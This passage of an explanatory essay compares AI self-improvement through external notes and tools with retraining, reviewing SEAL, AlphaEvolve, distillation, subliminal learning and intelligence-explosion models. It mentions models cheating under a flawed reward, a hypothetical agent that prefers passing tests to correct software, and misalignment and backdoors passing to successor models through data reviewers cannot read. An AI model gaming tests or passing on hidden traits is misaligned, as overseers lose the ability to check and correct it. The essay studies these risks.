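Both judgments can be right, because losing six weeks to a rival is different from slowing the whole field by six weeks. Anthropic also didn't stop its other research, so its staff could keep looking for better training methods and building tools. But this doesn't show that external improvement would make up the lost time, since the continuing work could include further training of existing models. The estimate also comes from a model of AI progress, not from observing events, and it doesn't measure what Anthropic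 said the delay was for. The delay could be worthwhile if it prevents someone from stealing the weights, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

Waiting before using a finished model for research might slow progress more. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research throughout takeoff, full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that even this kind of wait has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

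They could also improve that older model's scaffold while they wait. A company could forbid its own staff from doing this as easily as it can postpone a training run. It would have much less control over customers who build their own tools around a model it has released, and almost none over people who have downloaded the weights.

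## When an AI's own output trains its successor

Notes, tools and datasets stored outside an AI's weights can still affect the weights of a later model. A company whose agent has spent a year fixing bugs will have thousands of tested repairs, and training the next model on them is an obvious step. An AI can influence a later model's weights by writing its training data, by writing code that makes training faster or better, or by slowly working out answers that the later model learns to give at once.

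### Writing the training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, taught a model to write its own study notes and learn from them. Their system, SEAL, repeats four steps:

1. The model reads a short passage and writes several alternative lists of what follows from it.
2. For each list, the software fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the list, using a LoRA adapter.
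3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers train the original model to write more lists like the one that produced the best answers.

The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly without the passage. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised this to 33.5 per cent. Adding a list from the starting model gave 39.7 per cent, and adding one from the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3 per cent. After two rounds of practice, the small model's own lists gave 47.0 per cent.

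A text file would have done better on this test, because Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could already understand when they were in its context. Training stored those passages imperfectly, whereas a file would have preserved the exact text. When the model learned a series of passages, its answers about the earlier ones also got worse. The advantage of training is that the model no longer needs the passage in its context.

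SEAL's lists are written in ordinary sentences that people can read. But the reward depends only on the model's answers after training, so a list that also taught the model something extra, for reasons no reader could see, would earn the same reward. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), points out that such a system could in principle write any code to modify itself, including changes to its scaffold, but both studies let the model produce only training data and training settings.

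### Writing the training code

Google used AlphaEvolve, its system for finding better algorithms, to speed up the training of Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve runs on. Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become starting points for further proposals. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini's training. This made one kernel (a small program that runs on the chips) 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

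The two figures imply that the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 per cent. A separate AlphaEvolve program, which assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers, recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system's algorithms now run across critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

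The faster kernel gives the AI that wrote it much less influence over the next model than SEAL's lists do. It computes the same product as the old kernel, so apart from small rounding differences, a model trained with it should end up with the same weights, only sooner. An engineer can test this by comparing the two kernels' outputs. Other training code can't be checked this way. For example, if an AI rewrote the formula that scores the model during training, the new model would learn something different, and there would be no old answer to compare it with.

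### Distilling slow answers

Suppose the bug-fixing agent repairs 40 per cent of bugs when it answers immediately, but 80 per cent when it writes out its reasoning, tries several repairs and runs the tests. Its developers could collect the successful repairs and train the model to produce them directly. The new model might then repair 60 per cent immediately and 90 per cent with the slow procedure, and the developers could repeat the process with that model. Training a model to produce directly what a slower or larger system produced is called distillation.

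Christiano proposed something similar in 2023, in the discussion of his essay on language-model agents. He doubted that models that did all their difficult thinking in writing would stay competitive, so he suggested using written reasoning and smaller subtasks to improve performance, then distilling the result back into the model. The new model could learn by imitating the slow system, or from an overseer who rates each proposed action without waiting to see its outcome. Christiano thought the second method was about as safe as imitation and more likely to be competitive. One commenter weakly disagreed, and thought that moving away from imitation was more likely to cause trouble than building larger imitators.

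Either way, the process becomes less legible. Developers can still check the written reasoning behind every training example before they use it. But that reasoning shows how the slow system reached its answers, and the new model may reach the same answers in a single step, with nothing to read. Korbak and colleagues' best reason for expecting informative reasoning was that a long chain of thought has to pass through text. Distillation weakens that reason because it shortens the chain.

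### A preference hidden in numbers

A model can learn things from a dataset that a person would not find in it, contrary to what this discussion has assumed so far. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers give a model, called the teacher, a standing instruction that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550, and discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

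Code and written reasoning can carry traits in the same way, including harmful ones. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, list misaligned behavior among the traits that researchers have passed from one model to another. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds backdoors to the list, hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off.

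In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the effect required the teacher and student to start from the same model, or from models that behaved alike. They also proved a result about why a shared start matters. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it: if the teacher and student start with the same weights, a small enough step of imitation on any data can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own training goal. A simplified version of the proof takes only a few lines.

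Let the teacher's training change the shared weights by a small amount Δ_T. Its outputs on the number prompts then change by about JΔ_T, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student starts from the same weights, so the same table applies to it. If its training reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, one small step changes its weights by

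Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

where η (eta) is the size of the step and Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, we multiply the two changes together:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student moves partly towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways. The argument holds whatever the prompts are about. A student with a different starting point would have a different table, so the right-hand side would no longer be a square and the guarantee would fail. The result concerns only the direction of the change, so the effect on behavior might still be too small to notice.

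### How robust is the effect?

Nief and colleagues think subliminal learning is fragile. In the open models they tested, it was strongest when the LoRA adapter had an intermediate rank, weakened at higher and lower ranks, and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. The effect also depended on the standing instruction. With a rank-32 adapter, a student model whose teacher favoured wolves mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of answers when tested with the instruction used in training. With no instruction, the figure was 12.9 per cent, not far above the untrained model's 8.9 per cent.

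However, "artifact" may be too strong a word. Hu and colleagues used no LoRA adapter and trained only the table that turns pieces of text into numbers at the network's input. The effect was stronger than in the standard set-up, and it appeared even in Llama models that had shown almost none of it, so it doesn't require a low-rank adapter. In addition, the strongest and most consistent results came from OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't disclose.

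A shared starting model isn't always necessary either. Hu and colleagues selected existing examples instead of generating new ones. A small model scored 740,000 pairs of ordinary answers by how well each pair agreed with an instruction to be extremely sycophantic, and the researchers kept 25,000 high-scoring pairs. Training on these pairs made all five models tested more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the scoring model. Selecting examples in a similar way also spread misalignment. Training a successor from scratch removes the shared starting model that the proof relies on, but the developer still can't assume that none of the old model's traits will carry over.

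Vo and colleagues tested how long a trait lasts when each student becomes the next teacher. They fine-tuned a model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the first had generated, after filtering them, and repeated this for ten generations. Only the first model saw text about owls. When asked to choose an animal, it mentioned owls in every answer. The first students did so in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. These rates come from three chains, and the researchers chose two of them because unusually many of their first models' replies passed the filter, so the rates aren't estimates for a typical case.

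Without the usual standing instruction, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, so it also passed a test that it arguably should have failed. A probe of its internal activity still found part of the first model's change on all 20 test questions. When the researchers added the tenth generation's own internal change to an untouched copy of the original model, that copy started to mention owls, even without the instruction.

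### Why reading the dataset isn't enough

A person checking the numbers would find no reference to cats, because the filter removed everything except digits. The trait lies in how the numbers differ from those an ordinary copy of the model would produce.

In an invented example, an ordinary copy continues a certain list with 533 in 30 per cent of cases, and the cat-loving copy does so in 33 per cent. No single reply is suspicious, but over 10,000 replies to that list, we would expect the cat-loving copy to give 533 3,300 times instead of 3,000, a gap more than six times the usual random variation. Someone who had only the dataset wouldn't know there was anything to explain. If they also knew the ordinary copy's percentages, they would be sure that something was different, though not that it had to do with cats.

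*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes related evidence from real models, where most of the transfer depends on a small set of positions in the data. At these positions, teachers with different traits would predict different text. Hiding them during training mostly removes the effect, but finding them requires running the models.

Having another AI inspect the dataset doesn't solve this. Cloud and colleagues found that language models couldn't infer the favorite animal from the numbers. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini examples from the data and had it propose a series of standing instructions, showing it the score for each earlier attempt. It didn't name the animal in any of the 20 runs.

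A purpose-built method called SALVE worked much better. It searches for the standing instruction that would make the original model most likely to produce the dataset. It first trains a string of numbers to take the instruction's place, then has the model put that string into words. It builds the wording sentence by sentence, keeping whatever predicts the data best. SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. One recovered instruction described an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

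So developers can screen a dataset by computing with the right model, but not by reading it. SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a direct change to its internal activity instead of a written instruction. A few sentences may not be enough to describe a trait that a model picked up during training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also acquire traits related to the teacher's, so testing the student afterwards for the teacher's own trait can miss them.

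Suppose the bug-fixing agent has come to care more about passing tests than about correct software. An engineer could review every repair in its record, find each one sound, and approve the whole set for training. The engineer still wouldn't know what else a model closely related to the agent would learn from the repairs.

### Is improving the data riskier than improving the architecture?

The research agenda *Supervising AIs Improving AIs*, which Quintin Pope wrote up from work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, anticipated some of these problems soon after GPT-4 appeared. It divides improvements into better training data and better training algorithms (including network architecture), and tentatively argues that improvement through data is riskier, for three reasons.

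The main reason is that models get most of their behavior from their data, while architecture changes tend to be "value neutral". An older design may be worse at learning from its context, but there is little reason to expect it to be more hostile to users. Pope also argues from a comparison with human culture and genes.

Subliminal learning supports this, since two students with the same architecture and task came to prefer different animals because different models had generated the numbers they were trained on. But the agenda also counts loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimize, as part of the algorithm. Those are hardly neutral, since a flawed reward was enough to make Yan and Hewitt's models cheat. The claim holds for a faster kernel and probably for most new network designs, but it fails for any change to what training rewards.

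Pope's second reason was that language models were already good at simple work on data but far from human level at AI research. This was more a reason to study data first than a reason to think it dangerous, and it is now out of date, because AlphaEvolve was improving Gemini's training code by 2025.

The remaining reason is that new algorithms seem unlikely to break existing alignment methods, because developers could still train a model with a new architecture on human feedback. That may be right about training, but oversight is at greater risk. Korbak and colleagues warned that a new architecture could end the written reasoning that monitors rely on.

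The agenda also warns that small faults could grow from one generation to the next. Suppose an AI cleans a collection of texts about some group of people by removing whatever it finds implausible. Half the texts are hostile and half friendly at first. If each round of cleaning keeps 95 per cent of the hostile texts and 90 per cent of the friendly ones, about 63 per cent of the collection is hostile after ten rounds. A model trained on the result might be more biased than the last, and each generation's filtering would then favour hostile texts more strongly.

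*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traits grow like this. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity and a superstitious belief in luck, then trained a series of successors, each on the previous model's output. When each successor started again from the original model and imitated its predecessor, the trait usually persisted or faded. It grew in only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents. With chat answers, one model's belief in luck grew when the researchers started from 24 examples and faded when they started from 26. Where traits did grow, the text tended to become incoherent, and one series of models ended up producing strings of lucky emojis.

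The exception was continual preference training, in which each model started from its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer the predecessor's answers over the original model's. Traits grew reliably, and the models often remained fairly coherent. When every round restarted from the original weights, the growth mostly disappeared.

This is reassuring about copying, which loses a little each time. It is less reassuring about filtering, which Roe and colleagues didn't test and which, like their preference training, pushes in the same direction every round. Their datasets were also tiny by commercial standards. But the contrast between restarting and continuing complicates the agenda's main claim, because the traits and the source of the data were the same in both cases, and whether the traits grew depended on the training procedure.

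### How much of the loop AI companies already run

AI already does much of the work that goes into new models, though the best-known figures measure different things. In an October 2026 securities filing, which the news site Infobae covered, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. That figure doesn't measure who decided what to build, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work. It also covers the company's code in general, so it includes routine changes to internal tools as well as changes to how Claude learns.

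In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This figure comes closer to measuring who directs the research, although Claude still worked under human supervision. It is also less reliable, because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it. If those models count too much work as led by Claude, the estimate is too high, though a steady bias wouldn't explain the steep rise.

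The two figures are compatible because, by Anthropic's numbers, Claude writes nearly all the code while people still lead most of the research. Neither figure measures how much of Claude's output becomes training data for the next Claude, which matters most to someone worried about inherited traits. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* describes a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that argues policymakers can't reliably tell how far companies have automated AI research and depend too much on what companies choose to disclose.

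### What survives when the files become training data

Goal stability is the first advantage lost, because training on an agent's notes changes the weights just as any other training does. Shao and colleagues' experiment with programming puzzles showed that training can be unsafe even when its content is harmless.

Reviewing the notes before training is still worthwhile, because a reviewer can correct a wrong leap-year rule, remove insecure code or throw out bad medical advice. But while the agent only consults a note, the model and the reviewer read the same words. Once the note becomes training data, the model can also learn from patterns in it that the reviewer cannot see.

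Developers have cruder ways to undo a mistake. Even if they know which training run used a bad file, they have to either restore the weights from before that run or repeat the run without the file. But testing gets easier, because there is again a single fixed version to test.

| | While the agent uses the files | After a model trains on them |
|---|---|---|
| Can the change alter what the weights contribute to the AI's goals? | No | Yes |
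| What can reading the files reveal? | Most of what the agent has learned | Errors in the content, but not side effects of training |
| Can developers remove one lesson? | Yes, if they find every copy | Only by retraining without it |
| Can they test one fixed version? | Only if they also freeze the files | Yes |

Developers can keep some of the protection by choosing how to train. Restarting from the original weights each round, as Roe and colleagues did, makes it harder for a trait to build up. Using a teacher and a student from unrelated families removes the condition under which subliminal learning is strongest, although the experiments on selected data show that this isn't a complete defense. Developers can also search a dataset with a method like SALVE before training on it.

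A later model can use a date library, a theorem or a faster kernel without training on it, so these can keep all their advantages. But companies always have a reason to train on notes, because notes take up context every time the agent reads them. A developer who values notes because people can read and delete them has to keep using them as notes, and give up that context on every task.

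## How fast each route could accelerate AI progress

Notes and tools help an agent as soon as it can use them, while a new model may take months to train. External improvement therefore starts helping sooner, but its gains could also run out sooner. Which matters more depends partly on where progress in intelligence comes from, a question people were debating before today's language models existed.

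### Shared content or better architecture

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing on a blog about whether one AI could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the exchange along with their 2011 in-person debate.

Yudkowsky thought AI progress could accelerate rapidly through changes to the AI itself. An AI that discovered a better architecture (the general design of a mind) could rebuild itself, use the improved mind to find the next discovery, and soon far surpass everyone else. He pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human one, but four chimpanzees together don't match a human's intelligence. On this view, improving a mind helps far more than adding others like it.

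One of Hanson's main examples was a case of external improvement. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, published a plan in 1962 for a team that would build computer tools and use them to build better ones. By 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. Yet the tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and the team broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

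Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed where the first humans succeeded partly because his team's inventions improved the team itself only slowly. A better computer mouse, for example, did not improve the engineers' brains.

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) said the key issue was how many powerful insights into thinking in general remained undiscovered, and he expected very few. He attributed humanity's lead over chimpanzees to culture, which lets people accumulate discoveries and pass them on. He thought future AIs would get their abilities mainly from computing power and a vast stock of mental content.

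Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate doesn't settle which route is faster, because Hanson's "content" and Yudkowsky's "architecture" don't correspond to external knowledge and weight changes. A language model learns much of its content from human writing during training and stores it in its weights, and retraining can add skills to a network without altering its design. The debate is still useful for identifying what could limit each route.

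Later events have supported Hanson on some points and Yudkowsky on others. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand as millions of logical statements. Hanson thought Cyc was promising, while Yudkowsky thought it understood almost nothing about the real world. Cyc's knowledge was external and readable, but today's leading models do not need it. A large store of facts was of little use without a system that could work with them flexibly.

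Progress since 2012 has depended on enormous increases in computing power, which fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter much more than hardware, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind about as capable as a person's. Hanson also expected AI designs to converge, so that one group's improvements would help the others, and nearly all leading language models are now transformers.

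Passing on what one network has learned is harder. Engineers can sometimes average the weights of two closely related models, but developers usually train a new model from scratch and reuse little of the old one, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

The evidence on human content is mixed. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without studying human games, which Yudkowsky took as support for his view. Language models are far more general, and they start from a large share of everything people have written. People who have reviewed the debate still disagree about whose predictions were better, partly because many were too vague to score.

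### How improvements could feed on themselves

In 2023, Cotton-Barratt considered how language models might set off a takeoff. He expected models that imitate human writing to improve more slowly as they neared human level. To go much further, he thought, they would need a process in which each improvement helped produce the next. He described several such processes.

In reflection, or repeated distillation, each new model learns the answers the previous one reached by thinking slowly, then thinks for longer to produce better ones. Progress continues only if extra thinking keeps helping, almost without limit. Cotton-Barratt thought that humanity as a whole probably meets this condition but that the models of 2023 probably did not. He guessed that each upgrade of the training text would cost between $100 million and $100 billion and might be worth years or decades of human progress, though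 he said both guesses could be far off. Reflection uses both routes, because the model thinks in text and training then moves the gain into the weights.

Improvements to scaffolding could lead to further improvements without any training. Language models can write scaffolds, so a better agent may write a better scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did for 80 rounds. Cotton-Barratt saw no natural limit, since a scaffold can in principle contain any program, including one that does all the thinking itself. Progress would accelerate only if the agent's ability to find improvements grew faster than the difficulty of finding them. He guessed that it would fall just short of this, but he had little evidence either way.

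Fine-tuning would need a continuing supply of useful data, which more capable agents might help gather from the real world. Cotton-Barratt was somewhat sceptical that fine-tuning alone would lead to runaway progress. He thought a mixture was most likely, in which better scaffolds improve reflection, reflection produces better training data, and the resulting models write better scaffolds and help design faster chips. Progress could then continue even if one of these parts stalled, so a limit on scaffolding wouldn't necessarily stop it.

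### What happens if scaffolding is neglected

Christiano worried about a sudden jump in capability that wouldn't require such feedback. If companies spent billions of dollars on larger models but only millions on the software that turns them into agents, many cheap improvements to that software would be left unmade. Once companies invested in it, AI could quickly become much more capable. Christiano called this an overhang, and argued that working on agents earlier would use up the easy gains while the models were still fairly weak.

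He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day in 2023, through better agents, would slow it by about half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 of a day. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful. On those figures, the half-day gained later would make up for the day lost in 2023. The speedup would be a net benefit if a later day were worth four times as much, but a net loss if only a tenth of a day were regained.

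Christiano was tentatively positive overall, but he strongly discouraged speeding up agents as a way to improve safety. He expected better agents to attract more investment in AI generally, which could leave less time to prepare.

The overhang is probably smaller now that companies sell agents widely and rely on them in their own research, but a new model can create another one. An old scaffold can help a newer model even more, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's did, so a company that releases a more capable model may get a second jump from existing tools.

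### When research speeds itself up

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published several models of what happens when AI takes over AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which one AI writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months and progress slows. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half and progress speeds up.

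Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, express this with a single number, r, the returns to research:

r = doublings of software capability ÷ doublings of cumulative research effort

Cumulative effort is all the work done so far, so 200 people working for a year count twice as much as 100. "Software" means everything except hardware, including training methods, data, tools and scaffolds, so r covers both routes. Software "doubles" when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

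Now suppose AI does all the research and the hardware stays the same. Each time software doubles, the AI does twice as much research per month. But the next doubling also needs more work than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/r). Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the time for each doubling, compared with the one before:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, this number is below 1, so every doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a month.

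| r | Change in time per doubling | Days for the next four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer each time | 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | None | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter each time | 27, 24, 22, 19 |
| 3 | 37% shorter each time | 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a little over nine months. That can't happen in reality because r must fall as software approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are. Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. In the first row, software becomes 32 times as capable in about ten months before progress slows further.

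Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in research effort with past improvement in algorithms. Estimates include 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. For AI software as a whole, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from the model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They think there is about a 50 per cent chance that software improvements alone would accelerate progress if people did nothing to slow it.

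One objection is that research needs computers as well as researchers. The software gains in these estimates came while hardware was growing quickly, so hardware growth may have caused some of them. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a model in which computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the input to research. In that model, doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed hardware counts as only a third of a doubling in effort, which cuts the effective r about threefold, to below 1. The paper proposes experiments such as giving researchers randomized computing budgets to see how much their progress depends on hardware.

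Forethought also allows for this limit in its paper on automated research, lowering its estimate of r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. It suggests the higher end if prompting and scaffolding can produce large gains, because experiments on them usually need much less computing power than training does. That would favor external improvement when chips are scarce. But testing agents still takes time, and the Darwin Gödel Machine needed two weeks for 80 rounds. None of these estimates is for external improvement alone.

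A chip design is also an external artifact. Davidson and colleagues think that r for chip technology is perhaps 4, and that there is a roughly 65 per cent chance that better chip designs alone would drive accelerating progress. But unlike a new note or tool, a chip design has no effect until a factory makes the chips.

### Waiting for training

A better tool helps immediately, but a better training method helps only once someone has trained a model with it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a self-described rough research note, gives two estimates of how much this delay would slow an acceleration driven by software, depending on how suddenly AI takes over the research.

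If progress accelerates gradually, retraining matters little. Suppose the pace of progress, ignoring retraining, would double after every five doublings of software. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long. Developers can halve training time by using one more doubling in training efficiency to finish sooner instead of to make a more capable model. The pace then doubles after every six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. This is like lowering r from 1.25 to 1.2 in the formula above.

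If the change is sudden, training might still take 100 days when AI research is already moving ten times faster than in 2025. In a simple spreadsheet model, retraining then causes a much larger delay. With one set of assumptions, software capability reaches infinity after about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it. If the first training run takes 30 days, the time with retraining falls to 10 months.

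This result doesn't show that external improvement is three times as fast. The version with retraining splits its computing power equally between training and research, while the other uses all of it for research, so part of the gap comes from doing less research, not from waiting. The version without retraining also isn't purely external, because it includes more efficient ways of running the model and perhaps fine-tuning, as well as better prompts and tools. Most importantly, both versions assume that software can keep improving at the same rate of return. The model measures how much a delay slows progress, but it doesn't show whether prompts and tools could carry progress as far as new training methods could.

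Retraining also needs data. An article from Forethought considers the objection that current methods might need millions of examples of people doing each job, which could take years or decades to collect. Its author doubts that this would stop progress from accelerating. Even so, the need for data could favor external improvement at first, because an agent can write a useful note after a single failure.

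### A race between the two routes

The point at which external gains stop matters a lot, as an invented example shows. Two copies of the bug-fixing agent start with equal ability. The first has a frozen model and becomes 10 per cent more capable each week by writing notes and tools. Its gains stop at four times its original capability, because the model can't use more complicated notes or tools. The second keeps no notes, but every 13 weeks its developers replace its model with a retrained one that is twice as capable.

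| Week | External improvement only | Retraining only | Both, if the gains multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3.45× | 2× | 6.9× |
| 26 | 4× | 4× | 16× |
| 39 | 4× | 8× | 32× |
| 52 | 4× | 16× | 64× |

The agent that improves externally is well ahead at week 13, even though a new model has just arrived. The two agents are level at week 26, and by the end of the year the retrained one is four times as capable. Which route looks faster therefore depends on when the agents are compared.

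The first agent's ceiling matters more than its weekly rate of improvement. If it improved by 20 per cent a week, it would reach its 4× ceiling in week 8 instead of week 15, but the retrained agent would still catch up in week 26. If the ceiling were 40×, the first agent would stay ahead until week 78. With the ceiling at 4×, a six-week training delay like Anthropic's would let the retrained agent catch up in week 32 instead of week 26, without slowing the first agent's improvement through notes.

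SIA offers some evidence that such ceilings exist, since its scaffold changes stopped improving results on all three tasks and training then produced further gains. But those tasks were narrow, and a frozen model with a new scientific theory might go well beyond what earlier tools allowed.

Most developers would use both routes. If the gains multiply, the combined agent reaches 16× in week 26, which is 26 weeks earlier than retraining alone would. The notes and tools no longer increase its growth rate after week 15, but people still have 26 fewer weeks to prepare for each later level of capability.

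Forethought argues that gains from better training methods and better scaffolds tend to multiply, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's success with newer models supports this. But the total would be below 64× if the notes repeated much of what the new model had learned in training, or if the scaffold were suited to how the old model behaved. A better agent might also help its developers finish the next model in 10 weeks instead of 13, so external improvement could speed up retraining even after its own gains had stopped.

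### What the companies' own figures show

AI companies already use agents to speed up the development of new models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined how much this has helped at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

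Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate rests largely on an index that combines scores from many tests. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This could mean that the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

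*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra calls this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that each gain in capability keeps speeding up the search for the next, which one period of faster progress can't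 establish.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks more closely at what agents can do. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

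Uneven ability limits how much agents can speed up a whole project. Suppose a project needs ten weeks of monitoring and ten weeks of that harder coding, and treat the success rates as the shares of the work that agents can finish instantly. People would still have to do 2.1 weeks of monitoring and 7.5 weeks of coding, so the project would go about twice as fast. Perfect monitoring would save only about two more weeks. Better monitoring also doesn't shorten model training, unless it catches a fault that would have ruined the run.

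Neither company's headline figure separates weight change from external improvement. METR's index rises when models score better, but a higher score could come from a new training method, better data or better tools for finding such methods and data. OpenAI's success rates don't show how much of the agents' success comes from their models' training and how much from their scaffolds.

The two routes may also be hard to separate because companies use one to advance the other. An agent writes code for an experiment, the experiment leads to a better training method, and the company uses that method to train its next model. The code and the result are external artifacts, but the largest gain may appear only in the new weights. Claude's large share of Anthropic's code and AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for Gemini are examples. To measure the routes separately, a company could pair its newest model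 with last year's scaffold and its old model with the newest scaffold, then compare how much research each pair gets done.

### Who gets the gains

The speed of progress matters partly because a developer that gets far ahead could gain power over everyone else. In 2008, Hanson argued that the leader's advantage grows when success depends on a few crucial design choices, and shrinks when leaked information and shared standards let others copy what works. The form of life we belong to seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less unequal results, which Hanson attributed mainly to information spreading more easily.

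External artifacts are easy to copy and often work with other companies' models, so they could help rivals keep up. But companies that share the same artifact may not benefit equally. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by about four times as many points as it raised o3-mini's. A company with more chips can also run a shared tool on more problems.

Companies also have good reasons not to share. Anthropic told METR that it had removed evidence from the assessment to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. A company could accumulate private tools and research notes and get far ahead without releasing a new model, and outsiders might not notice for some time.

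Publishing everything would create a different danger. The bug-fixing agent might write a program that finds security holes much better than any earlier tool. If the company published it, programmers could check their own software, but criminals could check that software too. Some organizations would take months to fix the holes, and some old devices would never be fixed. The company could reduce the harm by first giving the program to the people who maintain widely used software, though each extra recipient might leak it.

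Keeping knowledge in a model's weights also allows safeguards that a file lacks. Developers can train a model to refuse to help with an attack, and they can watch for misuse while the model runs on their own computers. A program that carries out the attack runs for anyone who has it. This advantage of weights is weaker when a company publishes them, because users can then train the refusals away.

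Cotton-Barratt's list of ways AI could lead to catastrophe includes two dangers from automated research. One developer could keep the results to itself and gain enough power to coerce everyone else, or the results could spread so widely that many people had access to a destructive technology. He wasn't comfortable putting the risk of existential catastrophe from either below 1 per cent. Some remedies conflict, since central control of automated research could prevent the second danger but make the first more likely.

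Sharing doesn't necessarily slow progress. A tool that every laboratory can use helps research in all of them, and each can build on the others' results. Hanson expected many parties to share the gains from advanced AI, but he guessed that the economy would take only a week to a month to double. People would have very little time to adapt to growth that fast, even if no single developer were in control.
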